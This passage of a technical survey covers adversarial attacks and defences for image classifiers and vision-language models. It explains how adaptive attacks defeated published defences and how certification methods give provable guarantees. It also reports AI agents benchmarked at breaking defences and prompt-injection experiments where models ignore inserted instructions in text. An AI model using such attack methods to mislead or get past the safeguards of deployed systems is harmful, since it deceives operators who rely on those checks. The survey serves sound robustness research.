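The first term measures how badly the activity fits the clean patterns, and the second, weighted by the matrix R, keeps the offsets small. A final pass through the network with these offsets gives the answer.

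Suppose a layer has two units that always have equal activity on clean images. An attack that changes (3, 3) to (4, 2) produces an error of 1² + 1² = 2, and an offset close to (−1, 1) repairs it. But if the attack changes (3, 3) to (5, 5), the error is zero and the system corrects nothing. The method relies on most harmful changes breaking the patterns found in clean images, so an attacker who knows those patterns can look for harmful changes that preserve them.

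Chen and colleagues reported 50% accuracy at 2/255 and 11% at 8/255. They computed the perturbations on the plain network, and argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to drive the offsets towards zero and compute gradients through the whole optimisation. Croce and colleagues reject both points, because an attack can succeed whatever the offsets are and an approximate gradient may be good enough. No trained model was available, so they trained their own, which scored 34.5% under the original kind of attack. They then ran the defence to obtain its offsets, treated these as constants, and took the gradient of the final pass only. With that gradient, 20 steps of PGD lowered accuracy to 9.5%, and a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size lowered it to 5.6%.

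A later design, *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (2022), also adds an offset uₜ to each layer's input xₜ, so that xₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(xₜ + uₜ), where Fₜ is the layer's ordinary computation. An attacker could try the same shortcut against this design.

### A stable neural differential equation

Closed-loop control computes its corrections separately for each image. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, instead train a layer in which small errors should fade without further help. An ordinary network first turns the image into a list of features, z. The features then change over time according to

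dz/dt = f(z)

and after a fixed time a last layer converts them into category scores. Points where f(z) = 0 are equilibria, because features that start there stay there. An equilibrium is stable if features that start nearby move back towards it. In one dimension, this happens when f has a negative slope at the equilibrium. With many features, the slopes form a matrix whose eigenvalues must all have negative real parts. Eigenvalues are expensive to compute, so the training encourages a simpler condition that guarantees the same thing: each diagonal entry of the matrix should be negative, and larger in size than the other entries in its row combined.

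The equation dz/dt = z − z³ shows how stability can either correct or amplify the error an attack causes. It has stable equilibria at 1 and −1, which could stand for "frog" and "cat". If an attack moves a frog's feature from 1 to 0.1, the feature returns to 0.998 by time 5, almost removing the error. If the attack moves it slightly further, to −0.1, it goes to −0.998 instead, and a marginal error becomes a confident one. The theory guarantees some safe region around every stable equilibrium, but does not determine how large that region is or whether a change of 8/255 to the pixels keeps the features inside it.

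Kang and colleagues also fixed the weights of the last layer to keep the categories as far apart as possible. On CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 0.1, this raised one network's accuracy under a single-step attack from 12.9% to 47.6%, but its accuracy under PGD rose only from 7.8% to 14.7%.

In the case study, Croce and colleagues tested a version built on an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack images computed on that network, but most of those images were clean for the reason above. When the researchers instead maximized the loss on every image, accuracy was 52.2%, lower than the 53.9% for the network alone. For a larger network, the reported accuracy was 71.3%, but the re-measured accuracy was 64.2%, lower than the 66.6% without the extra layer. The perturbations that gave the 52.2% result ignored the differential equation, so an attack through the equation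 might lower accuracy further.

### Reversal by a self-supervised signal

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) observe in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* that an attack on a classifier also disturbs other structure in the image. If so, restoring that structure should undo the attack, even without the correct label.

The measure of structure comes from a small network that reads the classifier's internal activity. It learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture, such as different crops, and dissimilar outputs for different pictures. When a new image arrives, the system makes several altered copies and scores how well their outputs match one another and differ from those of other images. It then uses 40 PGD steps to change the image so that this score improves, and classifies the result. As with Tent, the score is only a substitute for accuracy,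 and improving it does not necessarily improve accuracy.

Mao and colleagues say the defence still works against an attacker who knows about it. However, it scored 67.8% under AutoAttack, 64.6% under 50-step PGD and 63.8% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is a warning sign because AutoAttack should have been the strongest of the three. AutoAttack appeared weakest because it returns some images unaltered. Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence with BPDA, averaging gradients over 16 runs, and lowered accuracy to 58.4%, or 56.4% when the random seed was known. The model alone scored 59.4%.

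Two details of this test favoured the attacker. The researchers processed 50 images at a time instead of 512, which may weaken the defence. The released code also takes its comparison images from the batch under attack, so the attacker controlled those too. But when the researchers prevented the attacker from controlling the comparison images, the defence still did not beat the plain model, even under transferred perturbations.

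### Error-correcting output codes

None of these corrections has a known correct value to aim for. Output codes supply one by building a distance between categories into the answer, much as Hamming's code does for messages. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, give every category a string of bits, its codeword, and train the model to predict each bit. An ordinary classifier has one output per category, so its codewords for "frog" and "cat" would be 1000 and 0100, which differ in only two positions. In the codes that Verma and Swami prefer, any two codewords differ in half of their positions, as in this example:

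| Category | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Frog | 11110000 |
| Cat | 11001100 |
| Dog | 10101010 |
| Ship | 10010110 |

The model's outputs s(x) are numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is the category whose codeword Aⱼ is nearest:

answer = argminⱼ ‖s(x) − Aⱼ‖

Suppose a picture of a frog produces outputs close to 11010000, with the third bit wrong. This string is one bit from "frog", three from "cat" and "ship", and five from "dog", so the model still outputs "frog". An attacker who wants "cat" concentrates on the four positions where the "frog" and "cat" codewords differ. Flipping the third, fourth and fifth bits of the "frog" codeword gives 11001000, which is three bits from "frog" and one from "cat". The decoder then treats the sixth bit as the error and outputs "cat".

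The code helps only if the bits rarely fail together. Verma and Swami divided the bits among separate networks because correlated errors reduce the code's effective distance. Each network predicted a quarter of the bits, so even a 64-bit code used only four networks, and all four received the same pixels. PGD can optimise a single loss, such as how much nearer the outputs are to "cat" than to "frog", and push all the relevant bits at once.

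In the original tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 7.0% accuracy under PGD, and one network with a 16-bit code had 9.9%. With four networks, accuracy was 51.5% for a 16-bit code, 57.4% for 32 bits and 60.1% for 64. The adversarially trained network in the comparison had 47.0%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, doubted these results because accuracy was still nearly 40% at an attack budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so a working attack should leave almost no correct answers. The cause was a numerical problem in the code, which squeezed each output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, converted the results to probabilities and took another logarithm. If a raw output is 20, for example, the squeezed value is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it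 to exactly 1, and the computed slope can become zero.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the extra logarithm, and used a loss based on the gap between category scores. Accuracy at 0.031, or about 8/255, fell below 20%. They then aimed at each of the nine wrong categories in turn, restarted five times, and counted the attack as successful if it worked at any step of the search. Accuracy then fell below 5%, compared with the reported 57%.

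Output codes may still be better than ordinary voting. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) tested redesigned versions with adaptive attacks and found them more robust than regular ensembles of networks. A form of adversarial training made for such codes increased their robustness further, so the code was not the only source of protection in those tests.

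### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A more recent design takes its votes from inside one network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, shrink a CIFAR picture to widths of 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarge the copies again and stack them with the original. Each copy also receives random noise, a small shift, and changes in contrast and colour. The network processes the whole stack at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare the stack to the many slightly different views that the eye's constant small movements give the brain.

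They then attach a simple classifier to each intermediate layer. In a ResNet152, an attack on the final answer changed the predictions at only the last few layers, while earlier layers still gave the original category. They combine the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each category's highest score across the layers from all of that category's scores. Finally, it takes the third-highest score for each category.

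Suppose four layers give "frog" and "cat" the scores (5, 3), (4, 3), (4, 2) and (0, 20), where the attacker controls the fourth layer. A plain average favours "cat" by 7 to 3.25. After the first subtraction, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −1), (0, −2) and (−20, 0), and the second subtraction does not change them. The third-highest score is 0 for "frog" and −2 for "cat", so the extreme layer loses its influence.

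The best version, which combined three such networks, scored 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. With light adversarial training, it scored 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the standard error is about 4 points. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that attacks on their model often produced recognisable features of the target category, as attacks on truly robust models do.

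*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found severe gradient masking in the defense. The random changes to the input made the loss jump from one run to the next. CrossMax was a further obstacle because it uses the third-highest score, which comes from one layer at a time. Once an attack changes that layer's score enough, another layer takes its place. The inventors intended this switching, but it also makes the gradient a poor guide for attacks.

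The evaluators therefore computed perturbations on a copy of the model that simply averages its layers, and tested them on the real one. They used a single network trained with the released code, and attacked 100 images:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
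| The same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with another gave 10.9% and 13.6%. The versions with the highest reported scores were not public, so these figures do not apply to them directly.

The first version of this evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack exceeded its budget. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the total change was about 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255. The evaluators acknowledged the error and replaced their results with the figures in the table. They now recommend saving the attacked images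 and checking them with a separate program, which would have caught the mistake.

Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model and a correct budget. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. A lecture audience mostly chose "road" for an altered picture of a house and "mountain" for an altered picture of the sea. The evidence is two pictures and a short list of answers, and Zhang and colleagues found recognisable features in only some of their own attacks.

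### AI agents as attackers

Most of these re-evaluations used known techniques and mainly required time from people who could choose and combine them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues held that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents could carry out such attacks. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers, mostly with the researchers' original code, and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images whose changes stay within a fixed limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

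The best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. On the course exercises, an agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24, or 75%. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. On the research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences that used an outdated software library. These scores probably understate what current agents can do, because agents have become far better at programming since March 2025, when the scores were reported.

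At that time, an agent's failure to break a defence was weak evidence that the defence was robust. Agents reduced accuracy to 2.0% for k-Winners-Take-All and 6.4% for the "altered copies agree" correction, close to what human attackers had achieved. But they reduced it only to 62.9% for output codes and 83.7% for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, though human attackers had brought both far lower. The agents made no progress against the self-supervised reversal.

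A success is more informative, because anyone can verify it by measuring the changes to the images and running the defence on them. Carlini and colleagues caution that some of their versions may be simpler than the originals or use poor settings. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, researchers could run an agent against every new defence before publishing it, and against older ones such as CNN-F that still lack an adaptive test. Surviving a few such attempts would be a minimum requirement for taking a claim of robustness seriously.

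## Proofs: what detection and correction can guarantee

A proof can rule out every attack within a stated limit, including those nobody has thought of. Some theorems relate how hard it is to detect an attack to how hard it is to correct it, and others guarantee that no attack within the limit can change a system's answer on a given image.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

A code that can detect a certain number of flipped bits can correct about half as many. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a similar result for images. A classifier with a detector is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and either correctly labels or rejects every altered copy within ε. From such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects an image and correctly labels every altered copy within ε/2.

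The new classifier receives an image x̂, which the attacker has moved at most ε/2 away from x. If the detector accepts x̂, the new classifier returns the old classifier's label for it. If the detector raises an alarm, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the old classifier's label for that image.

The search can always succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image x′ first, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε away from x. Within that distance, the detector accepts only images with correct labels, so the label of x′ is correct too.

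Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε. The detector raises an alarm if the classifier assigns a different label to any image within ε/2 of the input. If an attacker has moved an image by ε to reach a wrong label, the classifier still labels the image halfway between correctly, so the detector raises an alarm. The detector rejects every clean image on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy is lower than the classifier's.

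Both constructions are impractical because they have to search too many images. For a CIFAR-10 detector with ε = 8/255, the search covers changes of up to 4 brightness levels in each of an image's 3,072 numbers, which gives nine options per number and about 10^2,931 images. A gradient search is much faster, but it can miss an acceptable image by stopping at a point where every small step makes the detector's score worse.

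### Testing detector claims for plausibility

The theorem is still useful for judging claims about detectors. If a detector is robust at ε, a classifier with the same accuracy at ε/2 exists, though it may be slow. Researchers can compare that implied accuracy with the accuracy of the best classifiers known at ε/2.

Tramèr estimates a detector's claimed accuracy by subtracting its false alarm rate, its missed attack rate and the classifier's error rate on clean images from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% against attacks with an L2 norm of up to 4.0, so its claimed accuracy was at least 56%. This implies a classifier with 56% accuracy against attacks with a norm of up to 2.0, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% accuracy against those attacks.

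The claims published for 12 of 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any then known. The results for feature squeezing implied a classifier with 67% accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best known classifier. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and researchers later broke several of them. For one MNIST detector, the perturbation budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the digit with another one.

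An implausible claim could still be true if an enormous search at test time provides robustness that fast classifiers lack. Tramèr doubts this because robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computation. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of their CIFAR-10 training images, but they do much worse on attacked versions of new images.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. The signature-guided verifier of 2026 missed 57.2% of attacks at 8/255 with about 5% false alarms. These rates amount to a claim of less than 40%, well below the 79% that classifiers had already reached at 4/255 in 2021. The claim is therefore plausible, but a stronger attack could still lower the figure. The check cannot be applied to a detector whose only published score against informed attackers is an AUC, such as the one based on response profiles,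 because many pairs of error rates fit the same AUC.

Results from certified systems closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a certified accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reaches 37% at 8/255. With current methods, letting a system reject images roughly doubles the perturbation size it can withstand at a given accuracy.

### A vote over noisy copies

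Randomized smoothing guarantees the answer itself. The system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing the winner. If the classifier gives the winning label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, the winner stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

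R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "frog" and 1% "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and the cloud moves with the image when the attacker changes it. The two percentages are all we know about the classifier, so the proof must cover the worst case, in which all the "cat" copies lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the attack. For 1% of a bell curve to lie beyond the boundary, the boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 2.326 × 0.5 = 1.16. If the attacker moves the image by less than that, the cloud's centre stays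 on the "frog" side, and the classifier still labels more than half of the copies "frog".

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the percentages alone cannot justify a larger radius. The proof makes no assumption about the classifier's design, so it applies to networks of any size, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%.

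### Estimating the percentages

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to find the label that is probably most common. They then classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label. If they reused the first 100 copies for the estimate, a label that came first partly by luck would get an estimate that is too high.

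A standard formula for proportions uses the count to calculate a lower limit that pA exceeds with 99.9% confidence. The calculation assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, so pB is at most 1 − pA and the radius becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), with the lower limit used for pA. If that limit is not above one half, the system abstains. The chance that it issues a false certificate is at most 0.1%.

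The sample size also limits the radius. If all 100 copies are labelled "frog", the lower limit for pA is 0.001^(1/100), or 0.933, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.75. If all 100,000 copies in a larger sample are labelled "frog", the radius rises only to 1.91.

If the system only needs to give an answer, without a radius, it can use fewer copies and test whether the winner's lead could be due to chance. With 100 copies, a 70–30 result passes the test at the 0.1% level, but a 60–40 result does not, so the system abstains. On clean ImageNet pictures, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. The theorem rules out a different winner within the certified radius, but the system can still abstain there. An attacker can make abstentions much more frequent by moving the image close to the edge of that radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

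*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that even a small rate of false certificates is unacceptable where security is critical. It belongs to a line of work that instead limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, which gives a deterministic guarantee.

### Adding a diffusion model

The vote helps only if the classifier can recognise noisy pictures, and ordinary classifiers do this badly. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a specially trained denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because it treats the denoiser and the classifier as one function. On ImageNet, this method certified 33% of images at a radius of 0.5.

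Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model. Such a model expects the same mixture as in DiffPure, √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, whereas smoothing produces x + σz. Multiplying the smoothed image by √α makes the two match when

σ² = (1 − α)/α

For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's brightness scale, α is 0.8. The system finds the noise level with that value of α, removes the noise in one step and classifies the result. It repeats this for every copy and counts the votes as before.

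Carlini and colleagues found that removing the noise over many steps, as DiffPure does, can produce a sharp picture of the wrong object, while a single step produces a blurred but mostly faithful picture. A newer sampler that takes 18 steps without adding noise did better than a single step, but it runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the system had these accuracies:

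| Noise σ | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the sample size, because with 10,000 copies the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ, even if every copy gets the same label. An operator has to choose σ in advance, so no single system achieves both the 71.1% and the 29.5%.

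The previous best result at 0.5 was 57%. At a radius of 3.0, however, an earlier method did better, certifying 23.4%, perhaps because diffusion models add more false detail when the noise is heavy. Part of the improvement came from a classifier trained on extra data. On CIFAR-10 at 0.5, a transformer with extra training data reached 63.0%, and a network trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%. After some training on denoised images, the second network reached 63.8%, slightly better than the previous best of 63.4%.

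Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on restricted ranges of noise to learn why an off-the-shelf model had beaten a purpose-built denoiser. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of images cleaned by a model trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% of images cleaned by a model trained on the full range. Training on other noise levels evidently improves denoising at each level.

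Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tries to remove specific weaknesses of this design. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the images the classifier was trained on. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level σ vary between images, which requires a new proof. The original proof assumes that σ stays the same when an attacker alters the image, but if σ depends on the image, the attacker might be able to change it.

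*RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict a cautious lower limit for pA, which replaces thousands of noisy runs with a single one. Its certified accuracy stays close to that of the full vote. However, the limit is calibrated on a set of images, and such calibration normally assumes that new images come from the same source. Because attacked images do not, the method seems safer for measuring a model on test data than for certifying images from untrusted sources.

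### What a radius covers

A radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 5 brightness levels to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture. Covering a change of 8/255 to every value would take an L2 radius of 1.7. The best certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 is 36.4%, and it would be lower at 1.7. The best adversarially trained network scores about 75% under attacks that can change each value by up to 8/255. On ImageNet, covering a change of 4/255 to every pixel would take a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

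The comparison partly reflects the difference between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and accuracy measured under attack, which is an upper bound. DiffPure, a similar system without a vote, scored 60.8% on CIFAR-10 when Li and colleagues attacked it with perturbations of L2 norm 1.0. The true accuracy of such designs at this distance probably lies between the certified 36% and the measured 61%.

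*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants of smoothing that certify regions of other shapes, and cites several negative results that point to an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. None of these radii covers a small rotation, fog or a sticker, each of which can change an image by much more than 3.0 in L2 norm. For example, a sticker that turns a 32-by-32 square from black to white changes the image by 55.

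### PatchCleanser: masking twice

An adversarial patch is a small region in which the attacker can change the pixels without limit, for example by printing a pattern and attaching it to an object. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against patches whose maximum size the operator knows. It covers parts of the image with blank masks and compares the classifier's predictions on the masked images.

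At least one mask must cover the whole patch, wherever it is. If mask positions are s pixels apart and the patch is at most p pixels wide, a mask width of p + s − 1 is enough. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, PatchCleanser uses six positions in each direction, at most 33 pixels apart, which gives 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels. If the patch were one pixel wider, it could sit where no single mask covers all of it, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

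In the first round, the system applies each of the 36 masks separately. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it runs a second round on each mask that produced a minority answer, meaning any answer other than the most common one. It keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the resulting answers match the minority answer, the system returns it. If no minority answer passes this test, the system returns the most common answer from the first round.

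To certify a clean picture of a frog, researchers check every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. There are 666 pairs. If the classifier answers "frog" for all of them, no patch of the permitted size can make PatchCleanser give any other answer. Let M be a mask that hides the attacker's patch. The attacked picture with M in place is identical to the clean picture with M in place, and the proof then covers the three ways in which the system can return an answer:

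- All first-round answers agree. One of them comes from M and is "frog", so the agreed answer must be "frog".
- A minority answer passes the second round. One of the added masks is M, which hides the patch and gives "frog". A wrong minority answer would therefore meet a disagreement and fail.
- The system falls back on the most common answer. If that answer were wrong, "frog" would be a minority answer from M. With M in place the patch is hidden, so every added mask gives "frog", and the system would already have returned it.

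The argument uses no probabilities or gradients, and it holds for any classifier. Knowing the weights or the masks does not help an attacker.

With a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was less than a percentage point below that of the undefended transformer. The best earlier defence had only 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy, because it relied on networks that process only a small part of the image at a time. On CIFAR-10, with a 2.4% patch, PatchCleanser had 98.7% clean and 89.1% certified accuracy.

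Certified accuracy falls as the attacker gets more freedom. It was 46.1% for a 64-by-64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-by-112 one. On 500 ImageNet pictures, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture, 49.8% against any rectangle of that area and 45.8% against two such squares.

Detection is again somewhat easier than correction. Minority Reports, an older defence that raises an alarm when masked predictions disagree but does not correct them, could certify up to 74.3% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch. But at a clean accuracy of about 84%, it certified only about 60%, much the same as PatchCleanser. Tramèr's theorem does not cover this case, because patch sizes do not add up as distances do. Two small patches in opposite corners make a change that a single patch could make only if it were the size of the whole image.

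### Later patch defences

Whether a picture meets PatchCleanser's condition depends on how well the classifier copes with hidden regions, which training can improve. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with a 2.4% patch. With two ordinarily trained networks, only 1.7% and 4.8% of the pictures met the condition and were certified. Against real patches, accuracy was about 76% without PatchCleanser and slightly lower with it, at 73% and 75%. Training the networks on masked signs raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, and accuracy against the same patches to 80.9% and 85.7%.

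*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) also improves classifier training. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies double masking to a network's intermediate features as well as to images, partly to save computation. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several correct labels.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has the highest reported certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, at 75.5%, with 84.5% clean accuracy. The paper lists 64.9% certified and 82.4% clean accuracy for the best earlier transformer, trained with MSGreedyCutout. CertMask uses only one round of masking, with the masks arranged so that exactly k of them, usually six, hide any given patch. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and some label appears exactly k times, the system returns that label. Otherwise,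 it returns the most common one.

The four theorems in *CertMask* concern how many masks are needed to cover a patch. They do not show that the voting rule resists an attacker, and a simple example suggests that it doesn't. By the paper's formula, a 2% patch requires 1,176 masks. Six of them hide the patch and give "frog", and the attacker can influence the other 1,170 answers. Suppose one of these is also "frog", perhaps because its mask hides most of the patch, and the rest are "cat". "Frog" then appears seven times instead of six, no label appears exactly six times, and the system returns "cat". The 75.5% figure should therefore not count as a proven lower bound. It may be higher than PatchCleanser's only because hiding one region spoils fewer predictions than hiding two.

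### Certificates for images in use

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean picture with a known label. An operator usually has neither, because the incoming picture may already carry a patch. The operator can instead check whether the answers for all pairs of masks agree with the answer for the unmasked picture, but *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this check fails on every successful attack against a certifiable picture. For example, the patch makes the unmasked answer "cat", but the mask that hides the patch restores "frog". The system may still return "frog", but it cannot certify that answer.

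A certificate for such a picture is possible in principle. Suppose a system provably gives the same answer for the incoming picture and for every version of it with one patch-sized square repainted. If the picture is a photograph of a frog with a sticker added, one of those versions is the original photograph, so the system gives the same answer it would have given for the original.

MRCert looks for a mask that, once applied, keeps the answer the same no matter which three masks are added next. That first mask presumably hides the existing patch. MRCert tests the extra masks because repainting a square elsewhere could add a second patch. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 pictures from each dataset with real patches 16 or 32 pixels wide. Among the ImageNet pictures on which the attack had succeeded, MRCert returned a certified correct label for 35.1% with the smaller patch and 24.8% with the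 larger one, while PatchCURE certified none.

The extra requirements lower the other scores. With a 32-pixel patch size, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean ImageNet pictures and PatchCURE certified 53.4% in the same tests, while both had a clean accuracy of about 81%. PatchCURE also recovered the correct label more often on the pictures with real patches (62.2% against 49.0% for the larger size). The guarantee assumes that the picture is either clean or a clean picture altered by one permitted patch. It does not cover a faint perturbation spread over the whole picture, because no mask would hide all of it.

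Even when all the assumptions hold, a certificate shows only that an answer is stable. If a smoothed classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph "frog", the formula gives "frog" a radius of 1.16. Researchers know the true labels, so they can exclude such cases from certified accuracy, but an operator sees the same certificate as for a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that this problem is worse for methods with low clean accuracy. They list a clean accuracy of 71.4% for a defence that classifies pictures from small visible pieces, about 10 points below MRCert, so that defence makes more mistakes on clean pictures that could be certified.

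An attacker who exceeds the budget can also cause certified errors. Changing the frog picture by slightly more than 1.16 might only tie the vote, but if the attacker keeps changing it until 99% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat", the system certifies "cat" with a radius of 1.16.

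## Experiments on vision-language models that check their answers

A vision-language model takes in an image and text and replies in words, so it can check its own answer. For example, it can describe the image, compare the description with its answer, and change the answer if the two disagree.

In most vision-language models, an image encoder divides the image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A language model takes these lists and the question as input and generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To correct a mistake, it could reason for longer, inspect part of the image again, compare the image with a written instruction, or vote over several answers.

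These methods draw on different evidence. When a model reasons for longer or answers the same question several times, everything it writes depends on the same encoder output, so one perturbation can mislead every answer. Cropping sends pixels through the encoder again, but the enlarged region still contains part of the perturbation, and an attacker who expects cropping can average gradients over many crops. An instruction adds information from outside the image, but someone has to supply the right information.

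An attacker may be able to ignore the language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a gradient attack that uses only the image encoder but misleads the whole system.

### Longer reasoning in OpenAI's o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reasoning for longer makes models harder to attack. In many text tasks, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In one arithmetic task, the attacker could insert text between two markers, and the model had instructions to ignore anything between them. The model could read the inserted text correctly and still disregard it.

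The image experiments used o1-v, a version of the o1 model that accepts pictures, and Attack-Bard, a set of 200 ImageNet-like pictures with perturbations of up to 16/255. Other researchers had computed these perturbations on several models so that they would transfer to Google's Bard. The attack succeeded if o1-v chose the wrong category. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that more reasoning lowered the success rate only from 46% to 39%, a difference of 14 pictures.

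Zaremba and colleagues describe this as a consistent gain in robustness. But o1-v also became more accurate on the clean versions of the pictures, so some of the gain may be better classification. The perturbations also were not computed against o1-v, and a white-box attack would probably have succeeded more often. A likely reason the results differ from those on the text tasks is that a perturbed picture has no markers around the attacker's part. The perturbation changes what the model perceives, so the model has no correct reading to reason from.

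Even in text, the benefit has limits. Attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long than for a typical time. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning helped open text models ignore inserted instructions in their final answers, but made the attacker's material more likely to appear in the reasoning itself. That matters if outsiders can read the reasoning, or if the model uses tools while it reasons, as a model that crops images does.

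### Three versions of LLaVA

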